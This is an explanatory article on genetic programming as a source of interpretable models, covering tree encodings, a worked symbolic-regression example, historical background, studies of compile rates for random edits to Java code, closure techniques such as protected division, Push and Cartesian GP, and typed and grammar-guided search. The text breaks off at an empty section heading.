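# Evolving interpretable models from human-readable program parts

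## How programs are evolved, and what makes a model interpretable

Genetic programming (GP) produces computer programs automatically, by a process modelled on natural selection. A GP system keeps a population of programs, runs each one, scores how well it does a task, and makes new programs by altering and recombining the better ones. The result may be a formula, a decision tree, a set of rules or a robot controller. When it predicts something from data, computer scientists call it a model, and GP is then a method of machine learning.

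Neural networks are the best-known of the other methods. A trained network is a long list of numbers, its weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them how the network reaches an answer. An evolved program consists of operations such as addition, comparison or "if", which a person picked before the search began, so somebody who knows those operations may be able to follow the whole program. That is why people are interested in GP as a source of interpretable models, meaning models whose own workings a person can follow.

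### Trees, building blocks and fitness

Most GP systems store a program as a tree. In the tree for x\*x + 1, the addition is at the top because it is calculated last. Its two inputs, the product x\*x and the constant 1, are below it, and the product's inputs, x and x, are below the product. Variables and constants have no inputs, so they are the leaves. In Lisp, the same tree is written on one line as (+ (\* x x) 1), with each function in front of its inputs. Any branch is a complete expression, so a system can cut a branch out of one program and insert it into another.

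The user chooses the building blocks, or "primitives", which are the functions, variables and constants that may appear in a tree. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008), a free textbook, lists arithmetic, sines, logical operators and loops among the common ones. For a floor-mopping robot, it suggests actions such as "move", "turn" and "swish-the-mop". GP seldom uses general-purpose programming languages. The building blocks form a small language made for the problem, and that language must be able to express a solution. For instance, with only the four arithmetic operations, x and some numbers, GP can approximate the exponential function but can't write it exactly.

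The system uses a fitness score to choose which programs to keep and vary. The score might be the total error of a formula on some data, the fuel that a controller burns, or the winnings of a game-playing program. To calculate it, the system runs the program on a set of test inputs and compares the results with what the user wanted. Often the user states the goal only through this score.

A run begins with random programs. The system grows each one as a tree from the top, picking a function at random and then picking its inputs at random, until every branch ends in a leaf. A depth limit stops the trees from growing forever. Then the system scores the population and chooses parents, most often by tournament selection, in which it draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the best score. A mediocre program sometimes lands in a weak group and wins, which helps keep the population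 varied.

Parents produce children in two main ways. In crossover, the system picks a random node in each of two parents, then replaces the branch at that node in a copy of the first parent with a copy of the second parent's branch. In mutation, it picks a random node in a single parent and replaces the branch there with a new random one. Some parents also pass unchanged into the next generation. The system scores the new population and repeats the cycle until a program is good enough or time runs out.

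Traditionally, crossover makes about 90% of the children and mutation about 1%, though Poli and colleagues report that an even mixture of the two also seems to work well. They advise a population of at least 500 and say that most runs last between ten and fifty generations. Most of the computing time goes into running the programs. A modest run of fifty generations of 500 programs, each tested on 21 inputs, requires 525,000 program executions.

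### One generation by hand

In ordinary regression, an analyst chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and the computer fits the coefficients. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data when its form is unknown. It suits GP well and is the usual teaching example.

Suppose that the data come from x\*x + x + 1, which the system does not have, and that the building blocks are +, \*, x and 1. There are five data points, and fitness is the sum of the absolute errors, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Among the random programs of the first generation are these two parents, and crossover makes the child on the right:

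```
 Parent A        Parent B        Child

    +               +               +
   / \             / \             / \
  *   1           x   1           *   1
 / \                             / \
x   x                           +   x
                               / \
                              x   1
```

Crossover picked the left-hand x in parent A and the top node of parent B, so all of B, x + 1, replaced that x. The child is (x + 1)\*x + 1, which expands to x\*x + x + 1.

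| x | Data | Parent A: x\*x + 1 | Parent B: x + 1 | Child: (x + 1)\*x + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Fitness (total error)** | | **3.0** | **2.5** | **0** |

The child has both the squared term, which only parent A had, and the linear term, which only parent B had. Poli and colleagues work through a slightly longer version with 21 data points, on which the same two formulas score 11.0 and 7.7. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a 2003 web page from Genetic Programming Inc., measures the area between the curves instead and gets 1.0 and 0.67. The ranking is the same under all three measures.

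A worse mutation could have replaced the 1 in parent B with a new branch x\*x. The resulting program, x + x\*x, is too low by 1 at every point and scores 5.0, twice the error of its parent. It would probably leave few descendants.

The successful crossover was lucky, but less so than it looks. Parent A has five nodes and parent B has three, so there are fifteen ways to put a branch of B into A, and three of them give a perfect child. Two of these are versions of (x + 1)\*x + 1. In the third, x + 1 replaces the constant in parent A, giving x\*x + (x + 1), which a reader recognises at once. All three score 0, so selection on error alone does not favour the one that is easiest to read.

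Real searches seldom finish after one generation. *Genetic Programming*, a chapter of Brownlee's online book of algorithms, gives a short Ruby program that looks for this same polynomial with a population of 100, tournaments of five and up to 100 generations. A random search is also not guaranteed to succeed, however long it runs.

### From Turing to Koza

The idea of evolving programs is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace it to Alan Turing, who in 1948 mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" as one route to machine intelligence. In 1950 he compared changes in a machine's program to mutations, with the experimenter's judgement, rather than an automatic fitness score, acting as natural selection.

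Early attempts to evolve programs were discouraging. R. M. Friedberg's "learning machine" of 1958, which altered a program's instructions at random and monitored the results, made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on a very simple task. In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed number of internal states. McDermott and O'Reilly consider his work probably the first successful genetic programming, in their broad sense of the term.

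Cramer (1985) came close to the modern form. He designed a small language in which a program was a list of statements, but found that crossover worked badly on these lists. He then turned the lists into trees, changed crossover to swap whole branches, and evolved a program that multiplied two numbers.

John Koza, a computer scientist, began working on evolving programs in about 1987 and turned it into a field. *Jaws 30*, a retrospective (Langdon, 2023), reports that his team published solutions to 81 different problems in five years, all with the same technique. Koza collected them in a 1992 book to persuade sceptics that one method could handle so many tasks, and Langdon attributes its 834 pages to the strength of their doubt. Random changes to programs looked hopeless because even a misplaced comma can stop a program from running. Koza avoided this by varying trees of compatible building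 blocks, so that changes could not cause syntax errors. He also used very little mutation in these experiments, to show that genetic programming was not just random search.

### Models that people can read, and models that someone explains afterwards

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black-box model as one that is proprietary or whose calculations are too complicated for a person to understand. An interpretable model provides the reasoning for each prediction.

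Someone who needs to know why a model gave an answer can build an interpretable model from the start, or train a black box and then offer as an explanation a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the second method is wrong for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment.

Her main argument is that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box. So an explanation that still needs its black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which ones.

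Even if the second model makes the same predictions as the first, it may calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing so too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS had been a readable model, ProPublica could have checked directly whether it used race.

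Rudin denies that black boxes generally predict better than interpretable models, which is the usual argument for using them. She reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

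These cases concern tables of data whose columns mean something to a person. Rudin grants that for images, deep neural networks perform much better and interpretability is much harder to define. She also claims that high-stakes decisions may never need a black box, based on her work in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance. The argument about imperfect explanations does not depend on accuracy. It rules out perfect explanations, but does not establish how good an imperfect one must be when little is at stake.

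In principle, people can read an evolved formula directly, but it can still be too long to understand. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability can serve every field. For tabular data, she suggests sparsity as a useful measure, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A formula with four hundred operations would fit her description of a black box, a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, even if it used only symbols taught in school.

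### From readable parts to a readable whole

*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) argues that GP may produce interpretable models because it assembles them from functional building blocks. If people understand the blocks, and the search finds an accurate model, there is a chance that people will understand the model as well. The paper counts a model as understandable if it has a limited number of operations, put together in a way people can understand.

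Readable parts don't guarantee a readable model. A neural network also consists of simple parts. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a fixed function. Anyone with some mathematics can understand one node, but thousands of them together are the standard example of an opaque model. Genetic programming may produce a model with fewer parts, each with a recognisable job, in an arrangement that a person can trace. Nadizar and colleagues think that leaving this to luck is unlikely to give acceptable results. They want the search to optimise a measure of interpretability alongside accuracy, but they admit that such a measure is hard to define, because what counts as readable depends on the application and the reader's background.

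The argument holds only under two conditions. First, the search must produce working programs. This was easy in the example above because + and \* take and return numbers, so every swap of branches gives a valid formula. It is much harder in ordinary source code, where most random edits produce text that will not compile.

The other condition is that the result must stay small and orderly enough to read. Even the textbook run of Poli and colleagues, with only four programs, contains needlessly long expressions. One of its random starting programs is (x + 1) − 0, and another is x\*(−1 − (−2)), which equals x. The run's single mutation then replaces the constant 2 with x divided by x, a long way of writing 1. Each of these is easy to tidy by hand. Over many generations, though, evolved programs tend to grow without a matching gain in fitness, which GP researchers call bloat. A program can then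 become unreadable even though every block in it is familiar.

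## Why random edits to source code rarely compile, and how to make every program run

A string of seven symbols chosen at random from x, y, + and \* is a formula, such as x+y\*x+x, only if variables and operators alternate and there is a variable at each end. Two of the four symbols fit at each position, so the chance of a formula is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. In general, a random string of odd length n is a formula with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, and a string of even length never is. At 21 symbols, the chance is below 1 in two million.

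Editing a formula that already works is more likely to succeed. Replacing one of its seven symbols with a different random one leaves the formula valid one time in three, because only one of the three alternatives is the right kind of symbol. Deleting or inserting a single symbol always breaks it. Swapping whole branches of a tree avoids these failures, but most software is text in languages such as Java or C, which have many more symbols and much stricter rules.

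### What an altered program must survive

An altered program has to parse, so its brackets, semicolons and keywords must follow the grammar of the language. Every variable must also exist where the program uses it and hold the right type of value. The compiler checks all of this before the program runs. The program must then run without crashing or looping forever and give the right answers. The compile rate is the share of altered programs that the compiler accepts, and the pass rate is the share that compile and pass all the tests.

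This short Java method adds up a list of prices:

```
1  int sum(int[] prices) {
2      int total = 0;
3      for (int p : prices) {
4          total = total + p;
5      }
6      return total;
7  }
```

Deleting any one of the seven lines except line 4 produces a program that does not compile. Without line 1, 3, 5 or 7, the curly brackets no longer match. Without line 2, the variable "total" does not exist. Without line 6, the method returns nothing, although its first line declares that it returns an integer. Without line 4, the program compiles, but the method returns 0 for every list.

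Edits are more likely to compile if they remove whole statements, so that a loop is always removed together with its closing bracket. Apart from the bracketed blocks, this method has four statements: the declaration in line 2, the loop, the addition inside it, and the return. Two of the four possible deletions, the loop and the addition, leave a program that compiles, though both programs still return 0.

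### A million edits to Java programs

In *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (2023), Petke, Alexander and colleagues measured these rates on real software. They work on genetic improvement, an evolutionary search over edits to an existing, human-written program. They started with ten open-source Java projects that passed their own tests, the largest with almost 500,000 lines of code. They used a tool called Gin to generate a million patches, each a sequence of one to five random edits. For each project and patch length, 10,000 patches edited lines and 10,000 edited statements.

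Each edit copied, deleted, replaced or swapped a line or statement, and the four operations were equally likely. Copied and replacement code came from the same class, the unit of Java code that contains the edited method. Gin edited only "hot" methods, where the program spends most of its time during the tests, so the tests exercised the altered code. Unlike a programmer or a language model, Gin chose its edits without regard to what the code does.

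After removing duplicates and edits that changed nothing, Petke and colleagues had these results for single edits (the pass percentages follow from their counts):

| | Line edits | Statement edits |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct edits | 73,301 | 61,066 |
| Compiled | 6,855 (9.4%) | 15,946 (26.1%) |
| Compiled and passed all tests | 4,537 (6.2%) | 10,312 (16.9%) |
| Passed, as a share of those that compiled | 66% | 65% |

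Compilation is the main obstacle. More than nine in ten line edits fail to compile, but about two thirds of those that do compile pass every test. Statement edits that compile pass at almost the same rate, so nearly all of their advantage comes from compiling more often. They cannot unbalance a bracket, and Petke and colleagues conclude from the compile times that they tend to fail later in compilation, for example because a variable is used outside the part of the program where it exists.

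A statement edit is usually larger than a line edit, with a median of three lines, so it may be fairer to compare it with three line edits made together. Those compile in only 1.3% of cases.

Deletion was the most successful operation. In the median project, 16.5% of line deletions and 30.2% of statement deletions passed all the tests, compared with 1.7% of line replacements and 9.6% of statement replacements. Petke and colleagues also tried every possible single deletion in the hot methods, and in one project 82% of the statement deletions passed. It is unlikely that so many of those statements were unnecessary. A test suite checks only part of what a program should do, and they suggest that a very high pass rate for deletions may be a sign of inadequate tests.

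Edits that failed at some stage also used most of the computing time in a timed sample, 95.7% for line edits and 85.7% for statement edits. A program that does not compile gives an evolutionary search very little information. It has no output, so a program with one misplaced bracket gets the same score as nonsense.

### How the damage adds up

An evolved program accumulates edits over many generations, and most patches by human developers also contain several edits. Petke and colleagues report that every extra line edit roughly halves the compile rate, while every extra statement edit lowers it by about a quarter.

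If these rates held exactly, about 0.6% of patches with five line edits would compile (9.4% × 0.5⁴), and about 8.3% of those with five statement edits (26.1% × 0.75⁴). The study's own figures support these estimates better for statements than for lines. With three line edits, halving predicts a compile rate of 2.35%, almost twice the 1.3% that the team found. With five line edits, the median pass rate across the projects was 0.14%, so either far fewer of the compiling patches passed their tests than with single edits, or fewer than 0.6% compiled. With five statement edits, the median pass rate was 6.2% (the paper's abstract gives a range of 2–6%), which is compatible with a compile rate of about 8%.

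A later edit sometimes repairs an earlier one, so a search that discards broken programs at once would miss some routes to a successful patch. Of the 11,259 successful patches that the team could trace through every intermediate step, about a fifth had passed through a broken stage, nearly always a failure to compile. Many of the repairs simply undid the damage, for instance by copying a deleted line back. Others were less trivial. In one case, an edit moved a variable to a place where it did not exist, and another edit deleted the whole statement around it.

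All of these figures are for edits to working code that people wrote. The rest of the program is still correct, and the inserted lines come from code that compiled elsewhere. A search that writes Java from scratch would have neither advantage, so its odds would be closer to those of the seven random symbols.

### One legal statement in an illegal place

Even a correct statement can stop a program from compiling if it is in the wrong place. In *Injecting Shortcuts for Faster Running Java Code* (2020), Brownlee, Petke and Rasburn tried to speed up three Java projects by inserting "break", "continue" or "return" at random points to make the program skip some work. They inserted 10,000 of each into each project, and only 1.3–18.3% of the results compiled, depending on the statement and the project.

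These statements are complete and correctly spelt, so the failures come from rules about context. "Break" and "continue" are illegal outside a loop, apart from a few special cases, and a bare "return" is illegal in a method that has to return a value. Java also forbids code that can never run, so a "return" in the middle of a block causes a compile error if other statements follow it.

The team then put the same statements inside a condition, such as "if (count > 0) return;", using a variable that existed at that point. Because the condition might be false, the code after it can still run, so Java does not reject that code as unreachable. The edits were still random, but their form now followed one more Java rule, and the compile rates rose to 3.2–55.8%. For "return" in jCodec, a video library, the rate rose from 18.3% to 55.8%.

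As in the larger study, most of the programs that compiled also passed all their tests. More than 60% did so in 17 of the 18 combinations of statement and project.

### Why many mutations do no harm

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues concluded that software is surprisingly robust, although these figures suggest that it is fragile. They made single random mutations to 22 programs, from short sorting routines to the search tool grep, and 36.8% of the mutants still passed every test. They call this share a program's mutational robustness and the harmless mutations neutral. They mutated only code that the tests run, because a change to unused code would pass trivially.

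Weak tests explain some of this result. Robustness averaged 43.7% in real-world systems programs, whose tests often covered less than half of the code, but it still averaged 26.7% in four sorting programs whose tests covered all of it. The team read 35 neutral mutants of bubble sort, a simple sorting method, and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed an unimportant internal detail, such as the order of two independent steps, and six did some redundant work.

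Schulte and colleagues counted programs that failed to compile as failures, so excluding such programs can't explain why their results differ from the other study's. But the two studies edited different things. Schulte and colleagues mutated C programs as trees of whole statements or as lists of assembly instructions, the elementary commands of a processor, and never as raw text. Assembly has no brackets to unbalance, and C allows some things that Java forbids, such as code after a "return". For bubble sort, 84.8% of the mutants compiled and ran without crashing.

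They also used only copying, deletion and swapping. Leaving out replacement, the least successful operation in the Java study, gave deletion a larger share of the total. The right comparison is therefore with the 16.9% of Java statement edits that passed, not the 6.2% of line edits. Differences in language, operations and tests could plausibly explain the rest of the gap, though neither study isolates their effects.

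The two studies agree that programs tolerate changes in what they do much better than violations of the grammar or of the rules about names and types. A program can often still work after its behavior changes, because there are many correct ways to do the same job, but the compiler rejects the whole program for a single violation.

A neutral mutation also doesn't improve a program's results on the tests it passes, but it may still be useful. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral mutants of each program without using any information about the bugs. At least one mutant happened to fix a bug in eight of the programs, and the mutants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs in total. Neutral mutations help a search that starts from a finished program, but they do little for one that has to build a model from nothing, since a random program has no good behaviour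 to preserve.

### Closure

Most GP systems avoid compile errors by evolving programs in a language where every combination of building blocks runs. Such a language has closure, which means that every building block accepts any value that another building block can produce.

Formulas made of +, \*, x and constants, like those in the first section, have closure. A comparison such as x > 3 can break closure because it returns true or false, which + cannot add. A function can also break it by failing on particular numbers, as division does when the divisor is 0.

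Koza replaced ordinary division with a "protected" version that returns 1 when the divisor is 0 and otherwise divides as usual. Suppose a mutation changes x / (x − 1) into x / (x − x). Ordinary division would fail on every input, but protected division returns 1, so the system can run the formula, score it, and let selection remove it if it is useless. Protected logarithms similarly avoid errors, usually by ignoring the minus sign of a negative number and returning 0 for an input of 0.

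The way a system stores its programs can also provide closure. The next three examples start from x\*x + x + 1, the target formula of the hand-worked run in the first section.

### Registers

In linear GP, a program is a list of instructions that read and write a few numbered storage places, called registers. Here, at the start, r0 contains x, r1 contains 0 and r2 contains 1. The answer is whatever r1 contains at the end.

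```
r1 = r0 * r0
r1 = r1 + r0
r1 = r1 + r2
```

If a mutation changes the + in the second instruction into \*, the program calculates x\*x\*x + 1. Any other change of operator or register, or any deletion, would also give a working program. Without the first instruction the program calculates x + 1, without the second x\*x + 1, and without the third x\*x + x.

Six of the seven deletions in the Java method failed to compile, whereas all three of these run. The registers exist before the program starts and always contain numbers, so no edit can remove a declaration or cause a type mismatch. The instructions also have no brackets around them that an edit could leave unmatched. Linear GP still needs protected division if its instructions include division.

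### A row of nodes

Cartesian GP stores a program as a list of integers that describes a network of nodes. Kalkreuth and Bäck (2024), in *CGP++*, explain the standard encoding. The nodes originally formed a rectangular grid, which gave the method its name, but later work mostly uses a single row. Each node has one integer for its function and one for each of its inputs, and a final integer selects the node that provides the output. With 0 for + and 1 for \*, the formula could look like this:

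```
node 0   x
node 1   1
node 2   1 0 0    node 0 * node 0  =  x*x
node 3   0 2 0    node 2 + node 0  =  x*x + x
node 4   0 2 1    node 2 + node 1  =  x*x + 1    (unused)
node 5   0 3 1    node 3 + node 1  =  x*x + x + 1
output   5
```

The system stores only the thirteen integers 1 0 0, 0 2 0, 0 2 1, 0 3 1 and 5. To read the program, it starts at the output and follows the connections backwards, so it never visits node 4.

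A mutation replaces one integer with another from the valid range. Here, a function can be 0 or 1. An input of node 5 can be 0 to 4, because a node can only use earlier ones, which also makes endless loops impossible. If the mutation changes the 3 in node 5 to a 4, node 5 adds 1 to node 4, and the output becomes x\*x + 2. The program now uses node 4, which was unused before, and no longer uses node 3.

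Changes to unused nodes are neutral by design. Kalkreuth and Bäck describe the usual search, in which one parent produces several mutated children. If no child scores higher than the parent, one with an equal score can replace it. Unused nodes can therefore change freely for many generations until a mutation connects them, and this drift can help the search escape a dead end.

### Typed stacks

Registers and nodes get closure by using one type of value throughout. Push, a programming language that Lee Spector and his colleagues designed for evolution, allows several types and keeps each on its own stack, or pile of values. Numbers go on one stack, for example, and truth values on another. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stacks for the types it needs and puts its result on the stack for the result's type. If a stack has too few values, Push skips the instruction.

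In Push, the formula is the sequence x, x, \*, x, +, 1, +. The table shows how it runs for x = 3, before and after a mutation replaces the first x with the truth value "true".

| Original instruction | Number stack | Mutated instruction | Number stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | true | empty |
| x | 3, 3 | x | 3 |
| \* | 9 | \* | 3 (skipped) |
| x | 9, 3 | x | 3, 3 |
| + | 12 | + | 6 |
| 1 | 12, 1 | 1 | 6, 1 |
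| + | 13 | + | 7 |

In Java, multiplying a number by "true" is a type error. Here "true" goes on the Boolean stack, where it does nothing. The multiplication has no effect because only one number is available, and the program continues and calculates 2x + 1.

### Closure for ordinary source code

These representations were all new languages made for evolution. In 2025, Craine and Porter's *Uniform Projection of Program Space Geometry for Genetic Improvement of Software* gave the same guarantee to Dana, a general-purpose language whose grammar resembles Java's. They believe their method is the first to do so without checking each mutation.

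Their system stores a program as a table of integers. Each row stands for one kind of code, such as an assignment, an arithmetic operation or a for-loop, and the numbers in a cell fill in the details. To turn a number into a variable name, the system divides the range of possible numbers into equal bands, one for each variable. For example, with numbers from 1 to 100 and four variables, 1–25 would mean the first variable and 26–50 the second. A mutation from 30 to 80 would then change the second variable into the fourth, and a mutation from 30 to 40 would change nothing. Every number corresponds to a legal choice, so every table produces a program that compiles.

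The system declares all the variables at the top of the program, so an edit can never remove a declaration or use a variable in the wrong place. This makes the language much smaller. Almost every value must be a non-negative whole number or a list of them, and the user must fix the number of variables in advance.

Craine and Porter tested the method by trying to speed up a hash function, which converts a piece of text into a position in a table. They ran each search ten times, with 30 programs over 30 generations. When mutations could change anything, the average improvement was moderate and the results varied enormously. Every program compiled, but many seemed to loop forever, so the system stopped them and gave them a very poor score. Others contained so many useless lines that they lost the time good mutations had saved. When the team fixed the structure to a single for-loop and let only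 the arithmetic vary, the search found a very good program within about three generations.

Closure removed the compile failures, but some of the programs then failed at the next stage. A program that compiles may still run forever or do nothing useful. The search worked well when a person who understood hash functions also restricted what it could build.

### What closure costs the reader

Protected division prevents crashes by changing what the division sign means. Suppose an evolved model for loan applications contains the term debt / income. A reader would assume that a higher value means a riskier applicant, and for most people it does.

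| Debt | Income | Ordinary division | Protected division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 0 | undefined | 1 |

The model treats an applicant with no income the same as one who could repay the whole debt from a year's earnings, but it treats an applicant with an income of 100 as two hundred times worse. Although the formula looks clear, someone reading it in the ordinary way would not predict this.

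The test data may not reveal the problem. If nobody in the data has an income of exactly 0, the special value never affects the fitness score. If a few people do, the search may keep the term because the value 1 happens to give good predictions for them, and the division sign then hides the rule "if income is 0, return 1".

Protected division also makes ordinary algebra unreliable. A reader would simplify (x\*x − 1) / (x − 1) to x + 1, which is 2 when x is 1. Protected division gives 1 there, so the simplified formula is a slightly different model. But x / x does equal 1 everywhere under Koza's rule, even at 0.

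The simplest way to limit the damage is to print the special case in the finished formula, so that a reader sees "debt / income, or 1 if income is 0". Another way is to use ordinary division and give the worst possible score to any formula that fails on the data. Each symbol then keeps its usual meaning, but the search again wastes time on programs that do not run, and the finished model can still fail on new data. Some systems replace division with the analytic quotient, a / √(1 + b²), which never divides by zero and has no sudden jump. However, few readers know this function, and it differs noticeably from a / b when b is small.

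The other representations have drawbacks too. In the mutated Push program, a reader sees a multiplication and has to follow the stack to discover that it never happens. In linear GP, r1 means x\*x after one instruction and x\*x + x after the next, so a name does not keep one meaning as it would in well-written code. A Cartesian GP program is unreadable as a list of integers, but the used nodes translate directly into a formula, and the reader can ignore the rest.

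Closure also permits combinations that run but make no sense. If every value is just a number, a formula can add a person's age to their income or take the logarithm of a postcode. Excluding these combinations requires specifying more about the building blocks than that they all produce numbers, usually with types or grammars.

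## Types and grammars that rule out invalid programs

Types and grammars let the user state in advance which building blocks fit together, so the search never builds the other combinations. In strongly typed GP, the user declares the types of each building block's inputs and output, and the system builds only combinations whose types match. In grammar-guided GP, the user writes a grammar, and every program must follow it.

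### Declaring the types

Montana (1994) described the typed method in *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming*, a technical report for the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman. A journal article with the same title replaced the report in 1995.

The user gives every building block a signature, which lists the types that go in and the type that comes out. Three functions and two variables are enough for an example:

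```
if    (Bool, Num, Num)  ->  Num
less  (Num, Num)        ->  Bool
add   (Num, Num)        ->  Num
x                       ->  Num
y                       ->  Num
```

A Num is a number and a Bool is a truth value. The function "less" returns true when its first input is smaller than its second. The function "if" returns its second input when its first is true, and its third input otherwise. So if(less(x, y), x, y) returns the smaller of x and y. The user also declares the type that the whole program must return, in this case Num.

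These signatures forbid add(less(x, y), x), which adds a truth value to a number, and if(x, x, y), which uses a number as a condition. Types can also be narrower than "number". *Consistent Feature Construction with Constrained Genetic Programming for Experimental Physics* (2019) gives vectors, matrices and angles as examples. A system with an angle type could reject programs that take the sine of anything else.

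### Growing random trees without dead ends

Types make it harder to grow a random tree. For example, a function may need a Bool when the depth limit leaves room only for a leaf below it. If the only available leaves, x and y, are numbers, nothing fits. The documentation of DEAP, a Python library for evolutionary computation, warns of this problem. DEAP picks typed functions at random and stops with an error if it then needs a leaf of a type that has none.

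Montana's method avoids the trap by preparing a table before the run. For each number of levels that remain below a node, the table lists the types that a tree can return and the blocks that can return them:

| Levels left | Blocks for a Num | Blocks for a Bool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x, y | none |
| 1 | x, y, add | less |
| 2 or more | x, y, add, if | less |

The system works out each row from the one above. With one level left, "add" is possible because both of its inputs can be leaves, but "if" is not, because its condition would have to be a Bool leaf and there are none. With two levels left, the condition can be "less", so "if" becomes possible.

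To grow a program of depth 2 or less, the system starts at the top with two levels left and chooses an option that returns a Num. If it picks "if" from the four options, one level remains. The condition must be a Bool, so the system has to use "less" with two leaves. For each of the other two inputs to "if", it can choose x, y or "add". Every choice in the table leads to a finished program, so the system never has to discard a half-built tree. GeneticEngine, a more recent Python system, keeps a similar record of how far each type is from the nearest leaf.

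### How much smaller the search becomes

The five building blocks are few enough to count every possible program. Ignoring types, a tree of depth d or less is either one of the two leaves or a function on top of smaller trees. If N(d) is the number of such trees, then N(0) = 2 and

N(d) = 2 + N(d − 1)³ + 2 × N(d − 1)²

There are 2 + 2³ + 2 × 2² = 18 trees of depth 1 or less, and 2 + 18³ + 2 × 18² = 6,482 of depth 2 or less. In each sum, the cubed term counts the trees with "if" at the root, because "if" has three inputs, and the squared term counts those with "less" or "add" at the root, which have two inputs each.

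With types, we count trees that return a number separately from trees that return a truth value. Six well-typed trees of depth 1 or less return a number: x, y and the four ways to add two variables. Four return a truth value. At depth 2 or less, the trees that return a number are the 2 leaves, the 6 × 6 sums and the 4 × 6 × 6 trees with "if" at the top, for a total of 182.

| Depth at most | All trees | Well-typed trees that return a number | Share |
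|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | all |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 6,482 | 182 | 1 in 36 |
| 3 | about 272 billion | 1,225,590 | 1 in 222,000 |

The saving grows quickly with depth, but the search does not become easier by the same factor, because the excluded trees include correct programs. Suppose that an untyped system treats "true" as 1, "false" as 0 and any nonzero number as a true condition. All 6,482 trees then run, and 18 of them return the smaller of x and y. Only 2 of the 182 well-typed trees do. The 16 extra programs are longer versions of those two, for instance with if(y, x, x) in place of x. A random well-typed tree is therefore correct one time in 91, and a random untyped tree one time in 360. Types make the search space 36 times smaller, but they make a random tree only about four times more likely to be correct.

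The type rules here remove every program that uses a number as a condition, such as if(y, x, x) where y is a number. The excluded programs would not help a reader, who would have to work out, for example, that if(y, x, x) means x.

### Crossover, mutation and generic functions

Typed crossover picks a node in one parent as usual, but in the other parent it considers only nodes that return the same type. Take these parents:

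```
A:  if(less(x, y), x, y)
B:  if(less(y, x), add(x, y), x)
```

If crossover picks less(x, y) in parent A, the only matching branch in parent B is less(y, x). The child is if(less(y, x), x, y), which returns the larger of the two numbers instead of the smaller. If crossover picks a number node in A, it can use any of the seven number nodes in B. Of the 48 ways to pair a node of A with a node of B, 36 match in type. If B were add(x, y), it would have no Bool to replace less(x, y), and the system would have to pick another node or leave the parents unchanged.

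Typed mutation deletes a branch and uses the table to grow a new one of the same type. EvolvingObjects' *StParseTree*, a reference page for a software library, lists gentler versions. One changes a single block into another of the same type with the same number of inputs. Another, called "hoist" mutation, replaces a whole program with one of its own branches, which shortens it.

A strict type system would need a separate "if" for numbers, truth values, vectors and every other type. Montana solved this with generic functions, whose signatures contain placeholders. The first input of a generic "if" must be a Bool, but the other two can be of any type as long as they match (University of Ottawa, *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming*, web page, 2001). When the system puts this "if" into a tree that needs a vector, the placeholder becomes "vector", and both branches must return vectors. Placeholders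 can also express the rule that an m×n matrix times an n×p matrix gives an m×p matrix, for any m, n and p.

Montana's report also added a "void" type, for instructions that do something but return no value.

### Writing a grammar

Grammar-guided GP starts from a set of rules for rewriting symbols. In the grammar below, E stands for an expression and V for a variable, and the vertical bars separate the options:

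```
E  ::=  E+E  |  E*E  |  V
V  ::=  x    |  y
```

To produce a program, the system starts with E and keeps replacing symbols until only ordinary text is left. One possible sequence, called a derivation, is E, E+E, V+E, y+E, y+V, y+x. The grammar can't produce x++y or \*y, so the search never tests them.

The system can store the derivation as a tree, with E at the top and each symbol's replacement below it. Crossover then swaps branches that have the same symbol at the top, so an E can only replace an E. Ványi and Zvada point out in *Syntactically Correct Genetic Programming* that such trees take more memory than ordinary program trees because they keep the intermediate symbols. In their example, a + b \* 2 has five nodes as an ordinary tree and fourteen as a derivation tree.

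Crossover also has to find a matching symbol in the other parent, which can be slow when the trees are large. Ványi and Zvada therefore proposed cutting branches out of many programs at once, sorting them by symbol in a common pool, and putting them back in random places where the symbol fits. They measured how long these operations took, but not whether the search found better programs.

A grammar can rule out more than its author intended. The one above has no brackets, so it cannot produce (x+y)\*x. If the search multiplies x+y by x, the printed text is x+y\*x, which a compiler parses as x + (y\*x). Ványi and Zvada's example grammar has separate symbols for sums, products and bracketed expressions, so the printed program always parses to the same structure as its derivation tree.

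### Programs as lists of integers

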